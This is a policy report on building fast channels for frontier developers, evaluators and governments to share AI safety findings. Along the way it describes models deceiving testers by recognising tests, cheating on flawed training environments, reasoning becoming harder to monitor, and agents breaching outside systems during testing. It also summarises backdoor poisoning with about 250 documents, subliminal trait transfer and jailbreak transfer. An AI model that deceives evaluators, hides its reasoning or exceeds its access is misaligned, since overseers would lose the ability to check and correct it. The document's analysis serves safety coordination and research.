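# Rapid information-sharing networks for AI safety among developers, researchers and governments

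## What is a rapid safety-information network, and why build it before a crisis?

A rapid safety-information network is a set of agreements, contacts and secure channels through which the organisations that build, test and oversee advanced AI can tell one another about new dangers within hours or days. Its core members would be frontier developers ("developers" for short), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies compete hard, but they use similar training methods, so a fault that one discovers may exist unnoticed in the others' models. Cybersecurity, disease surveillance and financial regulation already have such networks, but as of December 2026 only parts of one exist for AI.

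### A finding on a Friday

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon, researchers at one developer find that a common training method makes their model deceive its testers by behaving well only when it recognises a test. A rival uses the same method and plans to release a new model next month. The researchers want to warn the rival, but several things have to happen first.

They have to confirm the finding by ruling out a bug in their test and repeating the result on a second model. Someone with authority must then approve sending confidential research outside the company, and if nobody has decided in advance who that is, the request passes from one manager to the next. Lawyers ask whether the message gives away trade secrets or could look like collusion under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Somebody has to work out whom to call at the rival, since a message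 to a general inbox may wait for days. The two companies negotiate a confidentiality agreement before sharing any details. The rival then runs its own check, because no company halts a costly training run on a competitor's word. It changes the method or delays the release only after that check.

The durations below are in calendar days and are invented for illustration. "With prior agreements" means the companies have already signed a confidentiality agreement, exchanged contacts, named who may approve a disclosure, and had lawyers clear that type of finding for sharing.

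| Step | Without prior agreements | With prior agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the finding | 4 | 4 |
| Internal approval | 4 | 1 |
| Legal review | 10 | 1 |
| Finding the right person at the rival | 3 | 0 |
| Agreeing on confidentiality | 14 | 0 |
| The rival's own check | 5 | 3 |
| Action | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **42** | **11** |

On these numbers, the rival first hears of the problem after 35 days without preparation and after 6 days with it. Preparation saves 31 days in total, 29 of them from approval, legal review, contacts and confidentiality. The rival's check is only slightly shorter, because the first company can send its test code, and confirming the problem takes just as long. If the companies had also agreed to share unconfirmed warnings, the rival could first hear after two days, but some warnings would be false alarms.

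Confirmation can take far longer than four days. Anthropic did not identify a January 2026 incident involving an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 until August. An automated search had missed the relevant transcripts, and the delay ended when staff came across them while gathering material to share with METR, an outside testing organisation. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. So the first row of the table could be seven months in a bad case.

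A milder version of the shared fault in the example has occurred in practice. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training favours whatever scores well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If the grader sees the reasoning too, a model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chains of thought in some of its training, and Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that Anthropic's error went unnoticed for a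 long time and followed a smaller error of the same type in one of those models. These errors don't prove that any model learned to hide its intentions. OpenAI found its own error by building an automatic detector and scanning past training runs with it. Because rivals can make the same mistake, they would want to hear about such a detector quickly.

### Who would need to hear

The Friday finding matters to more than one rival. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a private channel where members exchange certain security and safety findings. Evaluators such as METR are outside organisations that test developers' models or inspect their safety practices. A model that recognises tests would undermine evaluators' results, so they have as much reason as the rival to want the news.

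Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test models. CAISI does so together with developers, many of which have voluntary one-to-one channels with the US government, according to a statement to a House subcommittee by the FMF's executive director (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). UK AISI tests advanced models for the British government, for instance by measuring how well they can attack a simulated computer network.

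### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI incidents often conflate. Information sharing is the ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among several parties. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing and fixing a particular incident as it unfolds.

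| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all parties | Usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

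In the Friday example, telling the rival about the training method is information sharing. The developer may have nothing to report, since the model misled testers inside the company and harmed nobody. If the same model had escaped from a test and entered another firm's servers, a law might have required the developer to notify an authority, and its engineers would have been cutting off the model's access at the same time.

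The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues for keeping the activities apart because a company will limit what it says in a sharing forum if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. Its lawyers would go back to reading every message, and the legal review in the table of delays would stretch again from one day towards ten. The FMF would also leave most near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) to voluntary channels, because a broad duty to report might silence early warnings. In slides of the same title for a May workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the FMF states that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

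This reasoning is plausible, but the FMF's members are the companies that would bear the reporting duties, and the brief cites no case of a firm that stopped sharing information for this reason. In its 2024 proposal *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which has less at stake, also expects developers to withhold any information that increases their legal exposure. It proposes a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects defined conduct from liability if stated conditions are met.

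GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, also proposes piloting safe harbors, but unlike the FMF, it recommends that the law require developers to report near misses. Kara draws on evidence from 2026, when the public learned of break-ins by AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' announcements and the breached companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

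The disagreement is about whether legal protection can restore the candour that would be lost under a duty to report. Nobody has tried this with frontier developers. Much may depend on who receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by other government agencies. A company's lawyers will worry less about a recipient that cannot punish the company. Governments may act before the question is settled. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed the pilot in October 2026 so that other countries and companies could learn from serious failures. The pilot would deliberately combine reporting with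 sharing.

### Why start early

The FMF's history shows how slowly the groundwork goes. Its founders gave it a mandate in 2023 to set up trusted channels for safety information. The members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, and the FMF spent the following year designing the protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update of February 2026. The process took about two and a half years for six companies, all voluntary members. Some of that time was probably hesitation, and a frightened industry could surely move faster, but it would still be drafting contracts while the faulty method was in use.

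New models come out much faster than that. Meserole's testimony cites Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos model, dated 7 April 2026, and UK AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, dated 30 April. The 23 days between them are about half the delay without preparation in the Friday example, so a rival could easily release a model with the same fault before anyone warned it.

The methods may also change faster as AI takes over more of the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing progress,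 a larger request than a channel for warnings. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that developers should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. If a model that deceives its testers helps write the training code for its successor, five weeks of silence does more harm than it did when people wrote all the code.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. According to the paper, failures that one organisation discovers often stay unknown to the others until they happen again, and a warning about a vulnerability can lose its value within months as models change. Several authors disclose that they work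 for security companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, although those companies sell testing and monitoring more than sharing channels. The ranking shows what a small group of informed people worry about, but it does not measure how much harm faster sharing would prevent.

### Reasons to wait

People at rival companies already share safety information. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Companies can also learn from each other's public disclosures without a contract. After OpenAI announced that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems during testing, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had compromised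 three organisations (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Meserole, who runs one of the existing channels, told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. That advice assumes that somebody has already built such channels.

Informal contact works best for news that can be public anyway. Instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards cannot go into a blog post, and an employee who phones a friend at a rival about unreleased research may be breaking a contract. Developers without such contacts hear nothing. Fear of antitrust scrutiny extends to informal conversations too, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats it as an obstacle even to sharing in good faith. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to want something more formal, at least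 for safety standards. They hope to launch a joint standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The more serious worry is that rules written now will address the wrong threat. The FMF warns that today's norms will be hard to revise once a major incident forces decisions under pressure, which is a reason to avoid rushing the rules as well as delaying them. Its agreement covers weaknesses in models, but the examples it gives all involve an attacker: jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), adversarial inputs and data poisoning. A training method that teaches a model to deceive would probably qualify, but a cautious lawyer might take a few days to confirm that.

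This matters more for some preparations than for others. Lawyers can clear in advance only the kinds of finding that someone has thought of, so the nine days saved on legal review in the Friday example would shrink or vanish if the danger were new. The 20 days saved on approval, contacts and confidentiality would remain, because a signed confidentiality agreement and the phone number of someone authorized to give approval are useful whatever the finding is.

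## Which findings would rival developers need to share quickly?

Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, members may share findings in three broad categories: weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities of concern, which are AI abilities that could enable large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A safety team can't tell from the category whether to call a rival developer immediately or publish a paper later. That depends on who can act on the finding, how long it stays useful, and how much harm a leak would do.

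The table sorts findings into seven kinds on that basis. The times are rough estimates of how soon a danger could spread or the next model could come out. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. Poisoned data is training material that an attacker has planted or altered to change a model's behaviour.

| Finding | Who can act | Stays useful for | Least a warning must contain | Harm from disclosure | Commercial loss |
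|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that works on several developers' models | Developers with the same weakness | Hours to days | A few examples, the models tested, success rates | High: a leak arms attackers | Low |
| Stolen weights, poisoned data or a compromised supplier | Developers with the same supplier or data; security agencies | Hours for a live intrusion; until the next training run for poisoned data | The supplier or data source, dates, traces of the intruder | Medium: may tip off the intruder | Medium: embarrassment, exposed suppliers |
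| Hostile actor moving between services | Other services' abuse teams; police | Hours to days | Account identifiers, type of misuse, degree of confidence | Medium: exposes personal data, may bar innocent users | Low |
| Capability of concern that appears early | Developers close behind; governments; likely targets | Days to weeks | The ability, the test result, how much help the model had | High: shows attackers what to try | Medium: reveals the developer's lead |
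| Misalignment traced to a common training method | Developers using the method; evaluators | Weeks | The method, the symptom, a test for it | Low | Low to high, depending on the method |
| Test that no longer measures what it should | Everyone relying on the test | Weeks, until the next release decision | The test and version, evidence of the fault, affected results | Low, unless future models learn the giveaway signs | Low, but earlier safety claims suffer |
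| AI sharply accelerating AI research | Governments; heads of rival developers | Weeks to months | The measured speed-up and the work people still do | High: may start a race | High |

### Attacks and intruders

An attack on one developer's model concerns a rival only if it also works on the rival's model, and the evidence on that is mixed. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports success rates above 50% on image generators for prompts created against a different model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) warns that attackers can tune an attack on freely downloadable models and then use it on closed ones. But *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an attack image built on a small open model against two frontier models and found little benefit. The success rate rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The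 paper attributes this to the difference in size between the models.

The sender of a warning often can't tell whether it matters to the recipient. The warning therefore has to include examples that the recipient can run on its own model to find out quickly. Attackers would also want the examples, so the examples should go only to a few named security staff.

Warnings about hostile actors become outdated fastest, because someone banned from one service in the afternoon can open an account with another that evening. The second service needs the account details and a description of the misuse, but it rarely needs the person's conversations. If the first service has made a mistake, an innocent customer could lose access to every major AI model, so the warning should also include how confident the sender is.

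News of how an intruder stole a developer's model weights can't recover them, but it can still help other developers, especially if the intruder got in through a supplier they share. Developers usually have more time to warn each other about poisoned data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that takes nine months to discover that foreign agents have poisoned its coding model. It also reports a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training. Users could then bypass the safeguards of its R1 model. Other developers also collect public code, so it would have been useful for them to know where that text was before they assembled their next training sets.

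### Faults in training and testing

Flawed training environments from suppliers can cause problems even without an attacker. Developers buy some of these environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, from outside vendors. A September 2026 commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, mentions vendors shipping environments full of bugs. Some flawed environments reward cheating. Anthropic and OpenAI both traced model misbehaviour partly to such flaws and paused some of their training. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks.

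To confirm the cause, Anthropic trained a version of its Claude Opus model on 80 environments it knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and its rate of cheating on impossible tasks rose from 37% to 97%. Its overall grade in an automated alignment audit nevertheless improved slightly. A rival with the same flawed environments and a similar audit might therefore miss the problem, and warning it of the fault without supplying a better test would be of limited use.

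Audits can also fail when a model detects that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research altered a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test. Covert misbehaviour rose when they suppressed this reasoning and fell when they introduced it. A model may therefore score well only because it detected the test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

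A developer can't simply pass its measurement of this problem to a rival, though. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that questions chosen because they revealed one model's ability to spot tests could do little better than chance on another model. Rankings of models could also change depending on which model had produced the transcripts of ordinary use that served as the comparison. The warning should name the test and include transcripts, and each recipient has to measure its own model.

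A developer that finds a concerning capability in its model needs to share the finding before the next developer reaches the same capability, which may take only weeks, as with Mythos and GPT-5.5. To run the relevant test before release, the recipient needs to know what the model could do and how much human help it had, but not the prompts that elicited the capability.

Signs that AI is accelerating AI research are harder to share safely. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and discussed how to pace recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But a rival that hears that AI has doubled another company's research speed has a strong reason to try the same thing. It would be safer to tell a government body or an evaluator first.

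### How few documents can poison a model

Developers train models on text from the public web, which anyone can add to, so the same planted page could enter several companies' training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this at Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data.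 They trained each combination separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each version three times, for 72 models in all.

The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by 50.

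The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion on which the largest model trained. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, they would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a finished model. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

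These results don't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial model. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a different attack, which made models of up to 1.3 billion parameters favour one of two named entities. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model retained about 40% of the effect and the two largest retained less than 15%.

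Souly and colleagues published the result because an attacker has to plant the documents first, and defenders can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Defenders also can't guard against an attack they believe to be impossible. The team withheld its code and data. Publishing without them seems right for a general result, which stays useful for years and is needed by every developer. A developer that found actual planted pages would need to send the addresses to its rivals quickly and privately, since a public list would prompt the attacker to move the pages.

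### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that such text can pass traits from one model to another even when its content has no visible connection to those traits. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

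The original experiments worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when researchers passed data from GPT-4.1 to the Chinese model Qwen. This means fewer developers need a warning. Rivals usually build their own base models, so the main risk is within one company's series of models and among firms that build on the same open model. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on unnoticed faults.

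Backdoors, cheating and skills can pass this way too, not only a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. In both cases, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which would not be available to someone copying only its text. Text alone was enough to pass on a skill at counting letters. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy from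 27.3% to 59.8%. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences also pass between models that process images.

How much a developer should worry about subliminal learning depends on how it trains its models, and researchers changed their minds about this during 2026. In June, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so a developer that fine-tunes this way could have decided it was not at risk.

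A warning based on the June result would have been wrong by November. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest LoRA adapter, which fits the June result. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. A warning about this effect would need to include the training method and the amount of data, and the sender would have to be ready to correct it.

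Rivals have more reason to worry about a related attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model answer ordinary questions while favouring, for example, the United Kingdom, then filtered out every reference to the country. Student models from other families, including GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference. None of 11 methods of cleaning the data reliably stopped it, even when the filtering model had a full description of the attack. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that attributes the transfer between families to faint traces of the preference in the text, so this may not be the same effect seen with numbers.

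Draganov and colleagues also found that success depended on the share of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was as potent as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. But in the 250-document study the absolute number mattered, so a developer that reports poisoned data should give both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the dataset.

### Can a warning leave out the valuable part?

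Proposals for sharing often assume that a company can pass on a safety finding while keeping its capability research to itself. That assumption holds for poisoned web pages. A rival needs the addresses, the dates and a description of the planted behaviour, none of which would help it build a better model. The addresses could help an attacker, which is a reason to choose recipients carefully, but that risk has little to do with competition.

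When OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning, as Anthropic also did, the safety findings were harder to separate from commercial secrets. OpenAI could describe the mistake without revealing anything valuable, and it disclosed that the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research could not tell whether that was a lot, because OpenAI treats the size of the full training run as a commercial secret, and 1.5% of it may have exceeded the training in most published experiments on the problem. Redwood suggested that OpenAI publish how much the grader's access to the reasoning changed the scores, relative to their normal variation. This would not reveal the scale of training, but outsiders would still need the scale to judge the total effect.

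Developers cannot separate safety findings from commercial secrets when the dangerous method is also the valuable one. Around the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's new model also made it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, runs data through the same layers of a model several times. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it can make models considerably cheaper to run, but part of the reasoning no longer appears in ordinary language that people can check. OpenAI disputes The Information's reporting, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

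Whether or not Astra uses recurrent depth, a useful warning about the technique has to name it, and every rival then learns that a leading company may have found it worth using. Pachocki seems to have had a similar fear. According to the technology site TNW (2026), he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability".

A company can disclose that its model has become harder to monitor without disclosing the cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage in which OpenAI reported a decline in how much Astra's written reasoning revealed about its misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly report such indicators, perhaps every quarter or with each new model, though it warns that they may start to optimise for the reported number. Rivals can't learn from these disclosures alone which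 of their own methods to examine.

OpenAI went further in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without writing anything down. They use that ability as a rough indicator of how hard the model will be to monitor. Developers would also want this ability, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning is cheaper to run. The same measurement is therefore both a safety finding and a capability finding, and no rewording would let a developer share one without the other.

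## What do rival developers already share with each other?

Rival developers exchange jailbreaks, security warnings and some test results, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum. They have not published how much they exchange or how quickly, so outsiders can't tell how soon the Friday finding would reach a rival today.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including all six of today's FMF members, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. One commitment was to share information with governments and with each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but the White House created no way to check whether the companies did so.

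In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check compliance using what each company had published about its own conduct by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that a document showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six FMF members took the top six places.

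Four of the indicators concerned information sharing. Nine of the 16 companies had published evidence of sharing with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, usually the FMF. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to their models. All 16 earned the point for joining any kind of forum because they belonged to the institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to share confidential information with the government.

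The scores reflect what companies chose to publish. A company that scored zero may have shared findings privately, which it had never promised to publicise. A point shows that a company had a channel, but the company may never have sent a warning through it. The evidence also stops three months before the FMF's members signed their agreement.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) began by sharing findings that were already public. It briefed researchers at member companies on several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about hostile users, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six members signed the March 2025 agreement, which lets them exchange unpublished findings too.

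Two of the agreement's three categories are "threats", which covers attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities of concern, which include a model's ability to act autonomously. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can withhold a finding even if the agreement clearly covers it.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine purposes for which companies may use the information they receive. Five are defensive: detecting threats, improving safeguards, monitoring for misuse, finding weaknesses in the company's own systems and preparing for incidents. Three others are testing models, conducting safety research and writing internal safety policies. The last is safety-specific model development, such as generating training examples to close a known safety gap.

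These limits should make it easier for a company to admit a weakness, because rivals aren't allowed to use the information to build a better product. But the limits are hard to enforce, since an engineer who has learned why a training method fails can't forget it when working on the next model. In the Friday example, the rival could change its method to stop the deception. If the new method also made the model more capable, lawyers might disagree about whether the change was still safety-specific.

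In the first year, members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity.

The FMF reports that shared information led to concrete improvements in members' safety and security, but it doesn't describe any. It has not published the full agreement, the number of findings exchanged, how long they took to arrive or the penalty for misusing them. A low number of findings would not necessarily be a bad sign. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the FMF's director advised Congress that channels should favour useful signals over volume. The typical delay between a discovery and a warning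 would be more informative than the number of findings, and the FMF could publish it without exposing any vulnerability.

### Warnings about copied models

The best-known use of the FMF's channel concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but American developers object when foreign competitors distill their models on a large scale and against the developers' terms of service. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each warned about this practice in February 2026.

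Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect such attempts. This could help because a copier who spreads requests across several services may look like an ordinary customer to each one.

Meserole described the limits of this work to a House subcommittee on 4 June. He estimated that similar abilities used to appear abroad 12 to 18 months after the release of a leading American model, but that the gap had shrunk to between four and six months. He thought the growth of distillation was connected with the shrinking gap, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). He offered no evidence to separate the effect of distillation from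 that of foreign developers' own research.

The committee's summary omits Meserole's next remarks, which appear in Hendrix's (2026) transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. He said the information needed to counter distillation is scattered across many companies. Because of antitrust law, the FMF had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Its members had not discussed how to counter it at all. In writing, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

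Bloomberg's report and Meserole's answer are compatible. Members can apparently tell each other what suspicious activity looks like, but each has to decide alone whether to block a customer, because a joint decision could look like a boycott.

The FMF's caution about distillation is weak evidence that lawyers would block sharing the Friday finding, because cooperation on distillation probably carries more antitrust risk. These companies all lose money from distillation, so a joint effort to stop competitors from copying their products protects their sales, even if it also keeps dangerous abilities away from people who would remove the safeguards. A warning that a training method produces deceptive models may embarrass the sender, but it doesn't protect anyone's sales.

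OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators have nevertheless proposed a narrow antitrust exemption covering loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data.

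### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for misaligned behaviour. Each company gave the other special access with some safety filters relaxed, and each ran its own tests. The tests used simulated situations to see whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users, commit sabotage or try to preserve themselves. The companies published their results simultaneously in late August, about two to three months after testing began.

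No model showed severe misalignment, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's results. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with harmful requests more readily than comparable Claude models. Some gave detailed instructions for making drugs and helped with biological weapons and terrorist scenarios, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Claude models were more cautious but often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

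VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* adds that both companies found reasoning models harder to jailbreak than general chat models. Neither company could have established this as convincingly by testing only its own models, because a difference between two of them might come from some other quirk of that company's training.

The advantage of testing a rival's model over exchanging reports is that neither company has to explain how it trained anything. OpenAI could learn that GPT-4.1 helped too readily with dangerous requests without Anthropic knowing the cause. This works for faults that show up in behaviour, but it might not reveal a method that teaches models to recognise tests, since the model might recognise the rival's tests too.

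The benefit was also limited because any warning came after the models were public and customers had started using them. To get a warning before release, a developer would have to give a competitor access to an unreleased product, which is a much larger favour.

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The dispute may have had little to do with the tests, but it shows why access for safety work should have a contract separate from ordinary commercial use. The companies seem not to have held a second public round. They showed that cross-testing is possible, but one exercise is not enough to show that it would continue when relations were bad.

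### A planned standards body

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly proposed something similar on 14 July, according to the Chinese financial outlet 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

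The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. By late September they planned to proceed without the government and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

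The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also turn the labs' voluntary promises into specific standards, addressing some of the vagueness that Wang and colleagues found in the White House commitments. The working group had not decided what enforcement powers the authority should have, or whether it should test models itself, which CAISI already does.

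李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller Chinese-language account of the plan, names several people the group had considered for senior roles. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, and two potential scientific advisers, METR founder Beth Barnes and alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

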